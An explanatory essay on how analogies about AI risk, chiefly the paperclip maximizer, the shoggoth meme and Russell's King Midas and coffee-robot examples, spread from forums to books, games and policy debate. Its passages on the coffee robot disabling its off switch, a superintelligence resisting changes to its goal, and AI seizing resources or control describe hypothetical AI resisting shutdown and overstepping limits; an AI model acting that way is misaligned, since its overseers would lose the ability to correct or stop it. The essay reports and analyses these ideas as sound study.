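# How analogies and thought experiments spread ideas about AI risk and reached policy-makers

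## What the analogies are and what each is meant to show

Some researchers, company leaders and writers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. The technical case draws on decision theory and the details of how engineers train AI systems, which few voters or legislators have time to study. Since the early 2000s, people who hold this view have also argued for it with short, vivid analogies and thought experiments, such as a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips or a monster behind a smiling mask. People who find the fear exaggerated use analogies too, calling AI a tool or a parrot.

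*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023) collects 55 comparisons, from AI as electricity to AI as a judge. Only some bear on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

### Five kinds of message

Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), an essay published in the Financial Times that April, contains all five kinds of message that matter here. Ian Hogarth, who invests in AI start-ups, opens with a narrative, a message that tells of particular people and events in sequence rather than general facts and figures. At a dinner in London, he asked a researcher how far off artificial general intelligence (AGI) was, which is roughly a computer system that can do any task a human can. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher replied. Hogarth went home, thought of his four-year-old and grew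 angry. Later in the essay he argues with a number instead, writing that fewer than 100 people at the core AGI labs worked on alignment in 2021. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

Near the start of the essay, Hogarth gives AGI a second name, "God-like AI", because he thinks a three-letter acronym fails to convey its enormity. This is an example of framing, which means presenting an issue in a way that stresses some of its features over others. Both terms can refer to the same future machine, but "AGI" emphasizes the range of tasks it could do, while "God-like AI" emphasizes its power and the chance that nobody could control it.

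An analogy is a comparison that carries a conclusion from a familiar case over to a less familiar one. Hogarth's is with biology. Governments regulate "gain-of-function" research on viruses very strictly and have at times halted it, while new drugs go through an ordinary regulator, which suggests that oversight of AI could also vary with the danger of the work. (Some scholars separate analogy from metaphor. Maas uses the two words more or less interchangeably, on the ground that people seem to process both in similar ways.)

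A thought experiment is an imagined case built to test or illustrate a claim. Hogarth borrows one from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic, taking care to require that the by-products be non-toxic and not harm fish. The system develops a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every requirement, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone suffocates.

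The essay's meme is the shoggoth, a tentacled monster from the fiction of H. P. Lovecraft. A meme is an idea, phrase or image that people copy and often change. *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, an entry in the online meme catalogue Know Your Meme, traces the earliest drawing to the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest, who posted two shoggoths on 30 December 2022. One was labelled GPT-3, after an OpenAI language model. The other wore a small smiley face and stood for the same model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they rate well. Within a month, another user had replaced the shoggoth with the Leviathan from Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy.

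### The technical claims behind them

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described this worry mathematically. Suppose the world has *n* variables and the system's objective depends on only *k* of them. A system that optimizes the objective will often push the other variables to extreme values because nothing in the objective penalizes this, and people may care a great deal about one of those variables. In the ocean story, the instructions cover acidity, toxicity and fish but omit oxygen.

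The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) presented the idea before it had a name. In it, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal might be to serve humanity, or to make paperclips. The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely it is.

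Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) illustrated it with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot disables its own off switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell attributed this to the robot's fixed, definite objective, and said that a robot unsure of what people want would have a reason to let them switch it off.

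Misalignment can come about through outer or inner alignment failure. In an outer failure, the makers specify the wrong goal, as in the oceans example. In an inner failure, they specify the right goal but training produces a different one. For example, suppose engineers reward a program for reaching the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is always in the top right corner during training. The program may learn to head for that corner and keep going there after someone moves the cheese.

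Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) interprets this as a prediction about very capable machines with badly chosen objectives, and adds that the machines would not need to be conscious. He also describes a slower decline, in which people gradually hand over the running of civilization to machines and become too feeble to take it back.

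### The main pictures

Some of these analogies have no traceable author, though others are easy to attribute. The paperclip example also circulated on an internet mailing list around the time Bostrom wrote, and Russell adapted the story of King Midas from Greek myth. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, credited the contrast between growing AI systems and building them to his co-founder Chris Olah. Olah drew the contrast himself at the Vatican in *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026), though Hogarth had already written "we grow them" in 2023. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023.

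Some analogies are used to argue the other way. The stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance) comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. In a 2025 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for seeing AI as "normal technology".

| The picture | Who set it out, and when | The claim it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | Bostrom, 2003 | A very capable AI with a harmless-sounding goal could destroy humanity without any malice, by using up everything for that goal |
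| King Midas | Russell, 2014, from the Greek myth | A machine that does exactly what people asked can ruin them if they asked for the wrong thing |
| The gorilla problem | Russell, 2017 | A species that creates something more intelligent than itself may lose its say over its own future |
| Shoggoth with a smiley face | @TetraspaceWest, December 2022, according to Know Your Meme | Training on human feedback makes a model's surface friendly and leaves what lies beneath strange and poorly understood |
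| "God-like AI" | Hogarth, April 2023 | A superintelligent system could be beyond human control or understanding |
| "Grown, not built" | Olah, according to Amodei; Hogarth in similar words, 2023 | Developers set the conditions of training and do not design the mechanisms that result |
| Comparison with pandemics and nuclear war | Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI deserves a similar rank among the world's priorities |
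| Tool | No single author; Bostrom argued against it in 2003 | AI has no aims of its own, so the questions are how reliable it is and who uses it for what |
| Calculator | No single author | AI carries out mechanical operations, with nothing humanlike about them |
| Stochastic parrot | Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021 | A language model strings words together by statistical pattern, without understanding them |
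| Normal technology | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and people can keep control of it by ordinary means |

Russell used the gorilla and Midas analogies for different purposes in his 2017 talk. He began with the gorillas, whose ancestors' line also gave rise to humans, to describe a "queasy feeling" about making something smarter than one's own species. He said the feeling by itself recommends nothing except giving up AI research, which he, as an AI researcher, rejected. So he asked what exactly would go wrong, and used Midas to answer that people state an objective that is not what they want. He then used the coffee robot to explain why they might be unable to take the objective back. The gorilla problem is a worry about power that includes no mechanism, so anyone who hears it alone gets the conclusion without the argument.

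The paperclip maximizer and King Midas both illustrate outer alignment failures, in which somebody puts the wrong goal into the machine. Bostrom describes a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and Russell was still writing in 2022 of objectives "that we ourselves have inserted". "Grown, not built" fits inner alignment failures better. Amodei contrasts language models with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. Nobody writes the parts of a language model that way. He compares the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the high-level conditions that shape the growth. If nobody wrote the goal in, the system can end up with a different goal from the one its developers intended.

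That step needs a further argument, though, because growth is not in itself alarming. Olah told his audience at the Vatican that what has grown is more "subtle, odd, and beautiful" than science fiction had prepared people for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used almost the same phrase, *Grown, Not Crafted*, as a chapter title in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The shoggoth's mood also differs from its maker's purpose. According to *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, an essay on the meme's history, Tetraspace wanted a recognizable shorthand for something "inhuman and incomprehensible". Neither word means hostile, but a Lovecraft monster suggests hostility.

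People compare AI to nuclear technology to make several different points. The Center for AI Safety's statement uses the comparison to convey how serious the danger is, without specifying how the harm would come about. Hogarth used the first atomic test, in 1945, to point out that physicists had been able to show beforehand that the bomb would almost certainly not set the atmosphere on fire, while nobody can offer a comparable demonstration for large language models. Russell, in a set of lecture slides, cautioned against experts who say "never" by recalling that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933 and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Maas lists nuclear weapons under AI as a "critical strategic asset", a frame that draws officials' attention to races between states and might well make them want to speed up AI development.

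The reassuring analogies ("parrot", "tool", "calculator" and "normal technology") also serve different purposes. Hogarth cites Bender and Gebru as people who consider language models dangerous, partly because the public may take synthetic text for meaningful speech, so their parrot is a warning even though it undercuts talk of superintelligence. Russell, who fears loss of control, called the language understanding of the systems of 2022 "brittle and often parrot-like"; his fear concerned later systems. Some people who defend the word "tool" are not trying to play anything down. *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research by Making Science Public, describes a 2025 radiology paper that favours "tool" over "assistant" or "friend" because it keeps responsibility with the radiologist. The same survey puts "calculator" at the least humanlike end of a scale that runs up to golems. Of the four,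 "normal technology" most directly contradicts the warnings, since it makes a prediction about pace and control.

### Spread, persuasion and accuracy

Whether an analogy spreads, whether it persuades people and whether it is accurate are separate questions, but people who argue about AI often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

An analogy's spread can be measured by counting copies, views and mentions. The first shoggoth drawing had 621 likes when Know Your Meme recorded it, while a version that Elon Musk posted in February 2023 got 72,000 likes before he deleted it. Such counts are easy to get but hard to explain. Making Science Public notes that the stochastic parrot moved from an academic paper into public debate, and raises the question of why without answering it.

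To tell whether the shoggoth image has persuaded people, that is, changed what they believe or do, a researcher has to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not. Likes don't measure this. One commenter on the Know Your Meme page expected most lay viewers to take the shoggoth for a joke, but insisted that it was an "entirely unironic" attempt to communicate what these AI systems are. If the commenter was right about lay viewers, the image could reach millions of people without conveying the claim.

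It is harder to judge whether an analogy is accurate. Maas holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more tenuous or less suitable for some purpose. That seems fair for a bare comparison, but most of the claims in the right-hand column of the table can be true or false. Maas also names two ways an analogy can mislead: it can miss a key trait of the technology, or suggest one that the technology lacks. Analogies from both camps can mislead in these ways. Comparing a language model to a calculator suggests that it follows rules an engineer wrote down, which it mostly does not. The gorilla comparison misses that AI developers design the systems and decide whether to build them, whereas the ancestors of gorillas did not design humans and had no say in whether they appeared.

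People who spread these analogies sometimes deliberately separate how accurate they are from how well they reach people. The person who reposted Hogarth's essay on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been discussed, was pleased to see it displayed prominently on the newspaper's website, and later added that it had apparently been the most read story there a day or two before. The same person wrote that newcomers take publication in a major outlet very seriously, and that this mattered much more than whether Hogarth had got everything right on the first try.

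## The paperclip maximizer from mailing list to popular culture

The oldest known texts that mention an AI whose goal is to make paperclips date from 2003, and both Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have a claim to the idea. Bostrom used it in the paper that most later writers cite. Yudkowsky, who was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that he came up with the example and that most people have misunderstood it.

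### Who was first

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would radically improve human bodies and lifespans. He said he would be less disturbed by hostile AIs if he thought they had any redeeming qualities, but he expected only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal looks stupid to people only because they judge it with their whole moral make-up. He did not present the paperclips as a new idea or explain where an AI would get such a goal.

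Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, held from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and had posted it on his website by 5 August. He mentions paperclips twice, first as an example of an arbitrary goal that a superintelligence might have and would resist any attempt to change. He later describes the result, in which the machine transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

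Yudkowsky's message was public almost five months before Bostrom's paper, but that doesn't settle who thought of paperclips first. Authors submit conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom could have written his passage before March. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that both men belonged to the Extropians and often corresponded. Bostrom's reference list includes two works by Yudkowsky on other subjects, but he credits nobody for the paperclips. One of them may have got the example from the other in a conversation or a private email, or each may have thought of it independently.

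Yudkowsky has cautiously claimed to have originated the paperclip maximizer. "As far as I know, it's me," he told Sam Harris in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript published by MIRI, but he added, "It could still be Bostrom." His evidence was that somebody had searched the archive of the mailing list where the idea probably began and had found nobody mentioning paperclips before him. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older and fuller message that he remembered writing, but nobody is known to have found it.

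Such searches can miss messages. A later one found no mention of paperclips before June 2004 on SL4, another mailing list, which Yudkowsky had founded. But on 15 February 2004 he sent SL4 a message, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (2004), that mentions "a paperclip optimization process" as something readers already knew about. He was replying to Keith Henson, who had joked that the machine might also make report covers. A message from before March 2003 could have been missed in the same way.

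### Two readings

In Bostrom's paper, the danger comes from programmers who design the goal system badly. He assumes that a superintelligence could have a clearly identified top goal. He recommends building it that way because, he argues, a machine judges any change to its goals by its current goals, so a friendly machine would not choose to become unfriendly. By the same reasoning, the paperclip machine is dangerous because it would not choose to give up its goal of making paperclips. Bostrom concludes that people should be careful what they wish for.

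Other people left out two features of the paper when they retold the example. In the paper, a machine with the goal of making paperclips is one possible result of a mistake by its programmers, and Bostrom never writes that anyone asked for paperclips. The paper also ends by recommending that people build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could protect them from other dangers such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology.

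Yudkowsky described a different failure to Harris. He feared that an AI would end up with a "randomly rolled utility function". A utility function is a rule that scores every possible outcome, and nobody would have chosen this one. The top score would happen to go to "a particular kind of tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip". The shapes are tiny because, if every object scores one point, an AI gets the most points from a given amount of matter by making each object as small as the rule allows.

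In this version from Yudkowsky, researchers ask for something sensible rather than paperclips, but they fail because it is technically difficult to give an AI a particular goal and have it keep that goal. He said the people at Google "are not dumb enough" to ask for paperclips, and he compared stories in which somebody does to Hollywood plots that need a fool to get going.

The shape matters little to him. It stands for "something that is worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", and in a later online discussion he wrote that giant mechanical clocks would serve equally well. When asked there how likely the tiny shapes were, he guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on them, but thought this guess might be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

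The two readings call for different remedies. If the danger is a badly chosen goal, people can reduce it by choosing more carefully, and a listener may reasonably reply that no one would be foolish enough to choose paperclips. If the danger is a goal that nobody chose, engineers also need a way to get the goal they choose into the machine.

It is less clear that Yudkowsky had all of this in mind in 2003. He told Harris that he had been answering someone who asked what right people have to constrain things smarter than themselves. The March message reads like an answer to that question, but it mentions neither a random goal nor molecular shapes. Those ideas, or similar ones, appear that May in an argument with Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin who wanted governments to regulate AI. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky wrote that the scary part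 was someone getting the definitions wrong and building an AI that was "not doing what they thought it would".

Hibbard had proposed training AIs to value human happiness as it appears in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected on 29 May 2003 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy that goal too. Hibbard quoted the objection in his reply the next day and said that a truly intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with family life, food, shelter and freedom.

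The mannequins closely resemble the later paperclip shapes, except that they follow from a goal somebody chose. In the SL4 message of February 2004, Yudkowsky advised anyone who wanted something besides paperclips not to build a paperclip optimizer, as though people might build one on purpose. The surviving messages contain most of the parts of his later explanation, but none combines them. He may be correctly remembering a message that is now lost, or he may have worked out the explanation gradually and read it back into the example.

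He did not always give the explanation himself, either. That March, the economics website Econlib (2016) published a summary of his views in which he wrote that such a machine would harm people because it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips, not because it hated them. The remark explains why the machine would kill people but not how it came to want paperclips, so it fits both readings.

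### The wiki's "squiggle maximizer"

The forum LessWrong has had a wiki entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, since April 2009. For years the entry included the words "First described by Bostrom (2003)". It explained that paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to give an AI the goal of making them and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, making them stirs no strong feelings.

In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter about people who take the story to be about an AI told to make paperclips. He called the lesson they draw from it "false and not valuable". By 5 April 2023 the entry had a new title, "Squiggle Maximizer (formerly 'Paperclip maximizer')".

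Raymond Arnold revised the entry in two steps, according to the revision history of *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* on the Alignment Forum, a sister site that shares the wiki. The first edit replaced "paperclips" in the opening sentence with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles" and the credit to Bostrom with a reference to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom "circa 2003". It also added a historical note stating that the original lesson was about inner alignment failure. The second edit removed Bostrom from the credit, which now reads "First mentioned by Yudkowsky" on the Extropians list, and softened the historical note by attributing the claim about the original lesson to Yudkowsky.

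The softened note is more accurate, since the only evidence for the original lesson is what Yudkowsky said about it years later. The new credit is established only for the messages people have found so far, and it doesn't show that Bostrom took the idea from Yudkowsky.

Arnold left most of the body unchanged. LessWrong's current entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, starts with squiggles but still describes a machine with "one simple goal of maximizing the number of paperclips" and includes Bostrom's sentence about Earth and space. It still concludes that people would have to program a safe AI explicitly with human values, or with the ability to infer them, which sounds more like Bostrom's remedy than Yudkowsky's. Some users objected to the renaming. One argued that the paperclip maximizer had by then acquired its own meaning and lessons, whatever its inventor had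 intended.

### Forum jokes and the first outside readers

On LessWrong the machine became a stock character. Users often called it Clippy, after the animated paperclip assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office. Posts listed on the LessWrong page include "Extraterrestrial paperclip maximizers" (2010), "Ethical dilemmas for paperclip maximizers" (2011) and one about a Halloween costume (2017). The highest-scoring, with 418 points, is a March 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", whose title plays on the Office assistant's catchphrase. The jokes kept the single-minded goal and gave the machine a name and a point of view. They could leave out the argument because regular readers already knew it.

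Some outsiders came across the example through LessWrong. In October 2010 a Reddit user posted the wiki entry to a forum for programmers, where it got more than 460 points and 450 comments, according to Know Your Meme's *Paperclip Maximizer*. Outsiders in these years often connected the idea with Yudkowsky. A LessWrong post from July 2011 reports that the novelist who wrote *Robopocalypse* had cited "Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario". In 2012 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed it on his blog as part of Yudkowsky's case for friendly AI. Aaronson argued that calling such a machine a psychopath makes no more sense than calling a nuclear weapon one, because human norms never applied to it.

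### Bostrom's book and its readers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. It became a bestseller, which Ough attributes partly to Bostrom's knack for storytelling. The owl on its cover comes from another of his stories, about sparrows who want to raise an owl before they have learned to tame one. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised the book, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk.

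The book changed the example. Its paperclip AI manages production in a factory and has been given the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. In the 2003 version, factories came at the end of the story, when the machine turned the Earth into them. The book's version starts with a factory, whose owner presumably wanted paperclips. When Yudkowsky complained to Harris in 2018 that the story had been "a little bit distorted in being whispered on" into one about a paperclip factory, he was describing a version that Bostrom himself had published.

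Journalists passed on the version in which someone chooses the AI's goal. In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), based on a Skype interview with Bostrom that August, someone gives an AI "an explicit goal" such as maximizing the number of paperclips in the world. A month later Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, credited Bostrom with creating the thought experiment and condensed it to "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race." In Chen's version, the machine collects paperclips, makes itself smarter to collect more, then buys them, steals them and perhaps turns the Earth into a factory.

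A reviewer on the website Fourmilab expanded the factory scenario instead. In the reviewer's version, the factory's owners install a powerful computer to run design, production, purchasing and distribution, hoping to get ahead of their competitors. The 2003 paper does not include this commercial motive.

These writers kept Bostrom's main point, that a machine can be disastrous without being malicious. They reported him fairly, although Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, complained in his review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, that "mischaracterizations" of Bostrom's ideas were common despite all the attention. The journalists missed Yudkowsky's reading, in which the machine might end up with a goal nobody gave it. They would have had trouble finding that reading in 2014, because the wiki credited Bostrom and did not yet mention squiggles.

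### Universal Paperclips

In early October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a game anyone could play in a web browser, in which the player is the AI. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay published that November by the digital art organization Rhizome, describes the stages of the game. The player begins by clicking a button marked "Make Paperclip" and spends the proceeds on machines that make more. A program then learns to play the stock market, which earns money for machines much faster than selling paperclips does. "HypnoDrones", which the game presents as an advertising method, bring the world under the AI's control. Self-copying space probes follow, and eventually the whole universe becomes paperclips.

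Know Your Meme lists coverage on Kotaku, Boing Boing, VentureBeat, the AV Club and Kottke within weeks. The Verge and Wired wrote about it too, with more attention to the dangers of AI. (It wasn't the first such game. Earlier that year the developer Omar Rizwan had entered one in a programming contest.)

Lantz kept the goal, the drive to acquire resources and the ending. He dropped the programmers and therefore their mistake, so nobody in the game seems to have intended a different outcome. He added money, markets, advertising and the experience of wanting the number to go up. Rhizome's writer quotes late-night messages from a friend who was playing, including "I can cure cancer soon" and "my eyes hurt". A player can feel how a pointless goal crowds out everything else, which no earlier version offered. But the goal is printed on a button from the start, so a player learns nothing about how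 an AI might come to have a goal that its makers never intended.

### The machine as a corporation

The game also made it easy to see the maximizer as a business. The Rhizome essay calls Bostrom's example "a horror story about accumulation", and notes that others had said so before. It bases this partly on the experience of playing. Players first learn to pursue wealth, then have to retrain themselves to put paperclips ahead of money, and even then they are "just generating numbers". The essay faults Bostrom for criticizing the race to build AI but not the economic system behind it.

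In this reading, the profit-seeking company, or capitalism as a whole, already consumes the world for the sake of one number, as the original paperclip maximizer would. This version does not require superintelligence. It does not require a technical failure either, since a company that puts profit before everything else may be doing exactly what its owners want. The remedy is then political and has little to do with how engineers train AI systems.

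The link between dangerous AI and corporate goals dates back as far as the paperclip example. In the May 2003 exchange, Hibbard predicted that companies would build the largest AIs and give them corporate values, meaning profits, and he wanted regulation to prevent this. Yudkowsky agreed that such a goal would be "small and mean", but he thought the danger was that people who tried to build an AI to serve it would not understand their own machine well enough to avoid destroying the world. In his view, the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said".

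In his paper of the same year, Bostrom rules out treating companies as superintelligences. He accepts that they can do things no individual can, but argues that they are too loosely integrated to count as single intellects and do many things much worse than one person would. On that view, a company can have a goal like the maximizer's but lacks the maximizer's power to achieve it.

The corporate reading can also weaken the example's intended warning. Rhizome's writer considered a takeover by a single AI "remote", expected politics to disrupt the technology first, and thought that a machine clever enough to seize power would keep people as a resource. Readers who meet the maximizer in this form may end up worried about capitalism but not very worried about AI.

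LessWrong users have also used the term more broadly. In September 2021, one user posted that the financial columnist Matt Levine had spotted a real-life paperclip maximizer on Reddit, and an October 2023 post is titled "Non-superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal".

### Recent retellings

The Know Your Meme page, which shows 56,249 views, credits Bostrom and doesn't mention Yudkowsky. Its reference to the 2003 paper is directly followed by a quotation in which the AI realizes that people might switch it off and that their bodies contain atoms it could make into paperclips. Neither the quotation nor either of these points appears in the version of the paper on Bostrom's website. Readers of the page therefore get a fuller and more frightening argument than the paper made, misdated to 2003.

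Ough's 2025 book also mixes versions. It describes an AI "tasked with improving the output of a paperclip factory", a detail from the 2014 version, and then quotes Bostrom's 2003 sentence about Earth and space as the outcome. Ough discusses Yudkowsky at some length as one of Bostrom's correspondents, but introduces the paperclip maximizer as Bostrom's.

People still post jokes about the paperclip maximizer on LessWrong, but they are less popular. "Our Reality: A Simulation Run by a Paperclip Maximizer" got 32 points in April 2025, and an open letter that July asking the maximizer not to turn off the simulation got 14.

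*Let's make paperclips!*, an undated essay by Venkat Arun on a University of Texas website, gives the example an optimistic reading. Arun introduces it as a famous thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI, in which someone gives a capable machine a single objective. He then suggests that a world committed to making paperclips would be surprisingly rich, because it would need enormous amounts of steel, better ways of extracting raw materials, and missions to other planets. His optimism is possible partly because he starts from the version in which someone chooses the goal. A civilization might conceivably decide to make paperclips and benefit from the effort. The same reading doesn't fit Yudkowsky's version, in which nobody decides to make the molecular squiggles and nobody is left to benefit from them.

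## Why some pictures spread and others do not

Yudkowsky described both the paperclips and the tiny mannequins in spring 2003. The paperclips went on to appear in a bestselling book and a popular game, while few people outside LessWrong have heard of the mannequins. Both examples end badly, so neither the author nor the bad ending explains why the paperclips spread further.

Psychologists and anthropologists usually explain why an idea spreads by looking at its content. People may repeat an idea because it is easy to remember, frightening or moving. They may also repeat it because of who told them, or because they gain something by doing so. In a review of research on cultural transmission, Stubbersfield (2022) notes that scholars have mostly studied the effects of content separately from these social effects, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes.

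### Memory for slightly odd ideas

People expect animals, but not doors, to get thirsty. An idea is "minimally counterintuitive" if it breaks one or two such basic expectations and is otherwise normal, like a ghost that walks through walls but still has wishes and grudges. According to one theory, people remember such ideas best, which is why myths and folktales contain so many.

In *Memory and Mystery* (2006), Norenzayan, Atran and colleagues gave American students lists of 18 two-word phrases to memorize, some ordinary ("closing door") and some odd ("thirsty door"). A week later, 82 students took a surprise test. Those whose list had 13 ordinary phrases and 5 odd ones remembered more of it than students with other mixtures, though the difference was only just significant (p = .05). On lists with both kinds, students scored higher on the ordinary phrases (28%) than on the odd ones (22%),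 so any benefit from including odd phrases was to memory of the list as a whole.

The same team compared 21 well-known Grimm tales with 21 obscure ones, measuring fame by Google hits (an average of 8,404 for the well-known tales and 148 for the obscure ones). Of the tales with two or three counterintuitive elements, 76.5% were well known, compared with 30% of those with fewer and 33% of those with more. But the researchers chose the range of two to three after seeing where the famous tales clustered, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

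The type of oddity also seems to matter. Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, had 163 people in Britain and the United States listen to two invented creation stories, each about 850 words long, and retell them aloud after a five-minute distraction. Participants recalled 14% of the statements. The odds of recall were about 7.6 times as high for statements that broke an expectation about biology, but statements that broke expectations about minds had no advantage. This makes it harder to explain the paperclip maximizer's spread by its oddity, since a machine with desires is odd mainly because it has a mind.

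*Memory and Belief in the Transmission of Counterintuitive Content* (2016) adds the caveats that the memory effect shrinks as an odd idea becomes common and that people do not readily believe counterintuitive content. Someone could therefore remember the paperclip maximizer for years and still think it silly.

### Threats and strong feelings

Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer tested whether people prefer to pass on information about threats. Three of their four studies used transmission chains, a laboratory version of the game of telephone. According to their abstract, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), people preferred threats to other material, and a general preference for negative or emotional content did not explain this. The preference persisted even when the text presented the threat as very unlikely. In the fourth study, people showed the same preference when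 choosing what to learn. Their university, Washington University in St. Louis, called the result about unlikely threats surprising in *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior*, because one might expect people to share what is relevant or useful. If this result holds for AI, a warning about a tiny chance of extinction could spread about as well as a warning about a large one.

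People who pass on warnings may also gain by seeming more knowledgeable. *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015) reports five studies in which participants judged which of two sources knew more. Only one source had mentioned a danger, and participants tended to choose that source.

Retelling a story is different from sharing a post, though, so Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, tested the same short texts both ways. In the first experiment, 1,080 people in Britain formed chains of three, and each person rewrote a text from memory for the next. For each type of content, half the chains got a version with a negative, threatening or disgusting detail, and half got a neutral version. In the second experiment, another 1,200 people read the original texts and said whether they would share them on social media.

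The threatening version survived retelling better than the neutral one, but people were not significantly more willing to share it, either anonymously or with friends. Only negative content did better in both experiments. The difference between retelling and sharing matters for the shoggoth, which people spread by reposting a drawing rather than describing it from memory. *It happened to a friend of a friend*, a study of rumours, notes that a rumour people remember easily but never want to share will not succeed.

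The theory of emotional selection holds that stories survive when they provoke strong feelings, whether or not they are true or useful. Much of the evidence concerns disgust. As Acerbi recounts, earlier researchers had linked disgusting details to the success of urban legends, and one experiment found that people were more likely to choose to read, remember and pass on disgusting stories. Acerbi could not reproduce this. In his story about a hospital disease outbreak, a version that blamed contaminated feces in the toilets survived retelling no better than one that blamed touch. When sharing was anonymous, people preferred the version that blamed touch. Berl and colleagues found that unpleasant emotional content improved recall and pleasant content did not, so the evidence is better for unpleasant content in general than for disgust in particular.

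*Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* predicts that if people pay more attention to bad news and believe it more readily, beliefs about hazards should outnumber beliefs about benefits across a culture, especially where nobody can easily check the facts. Claims about superintelligence are hard to check, so the prediction should apply to them.

### Availability and retelling

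The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1973 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and others had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the more famous sex had more names on the list.

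On its own, this theory explains only how people judge danger. It can also explain how ideas spread if people who think a danger is likely talk about it more, because others then have more examples to recall. No superintelligence has ever taken over, so films and thought experiments may supply the examples instead.

Retelling also changes an idea. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported on British students who retold a Native American story about a war of ghosts. According to Norenzayan and colleagues, the students dropped some unfamiliar details, replaced others with familiar ones, and gradually left out the ghosts, although the story depended on them. But later experiments found that odd details survived three retellings better than ordinary ones. Norenzayan and colleagues suggest that participants in those experiments expected strange events or were trying to tell an interesting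 story. In Acerbi's chains, even the versions that did best lost information at each step.

### Paperclips against a technical statement

The paperclip maximizer and a technical statement of the same warning show how the theories differ. The technical statement might read, "High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and most final goals give a very capable agent reason to take resources that people need to live."

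| Theory | Prediction for the paperclips | Prediction for the technical statement |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for slightly odd ideas | People remember it after a week, because it combines an ordinary object with a strange machine | People forget it sooner, because nothing in it stands out |
| Preference for threats | People retell it, because everyone dies | People retell it equally often, provided they notice that everyone dies |
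| Emotional selection | People retell it and dwell on the human bodies | People rarely retell it |
| Availability | Listeners picture the scene easily and judge an AI disaster more likely | Listeners picture nothing, and their estimates barely move |
| Retelling chains | "An AI told to make paperclips kills everyone" survives, and the reason for its goal drops out | "AI is dangerous" survives, and "almost any" and "most" drop out |

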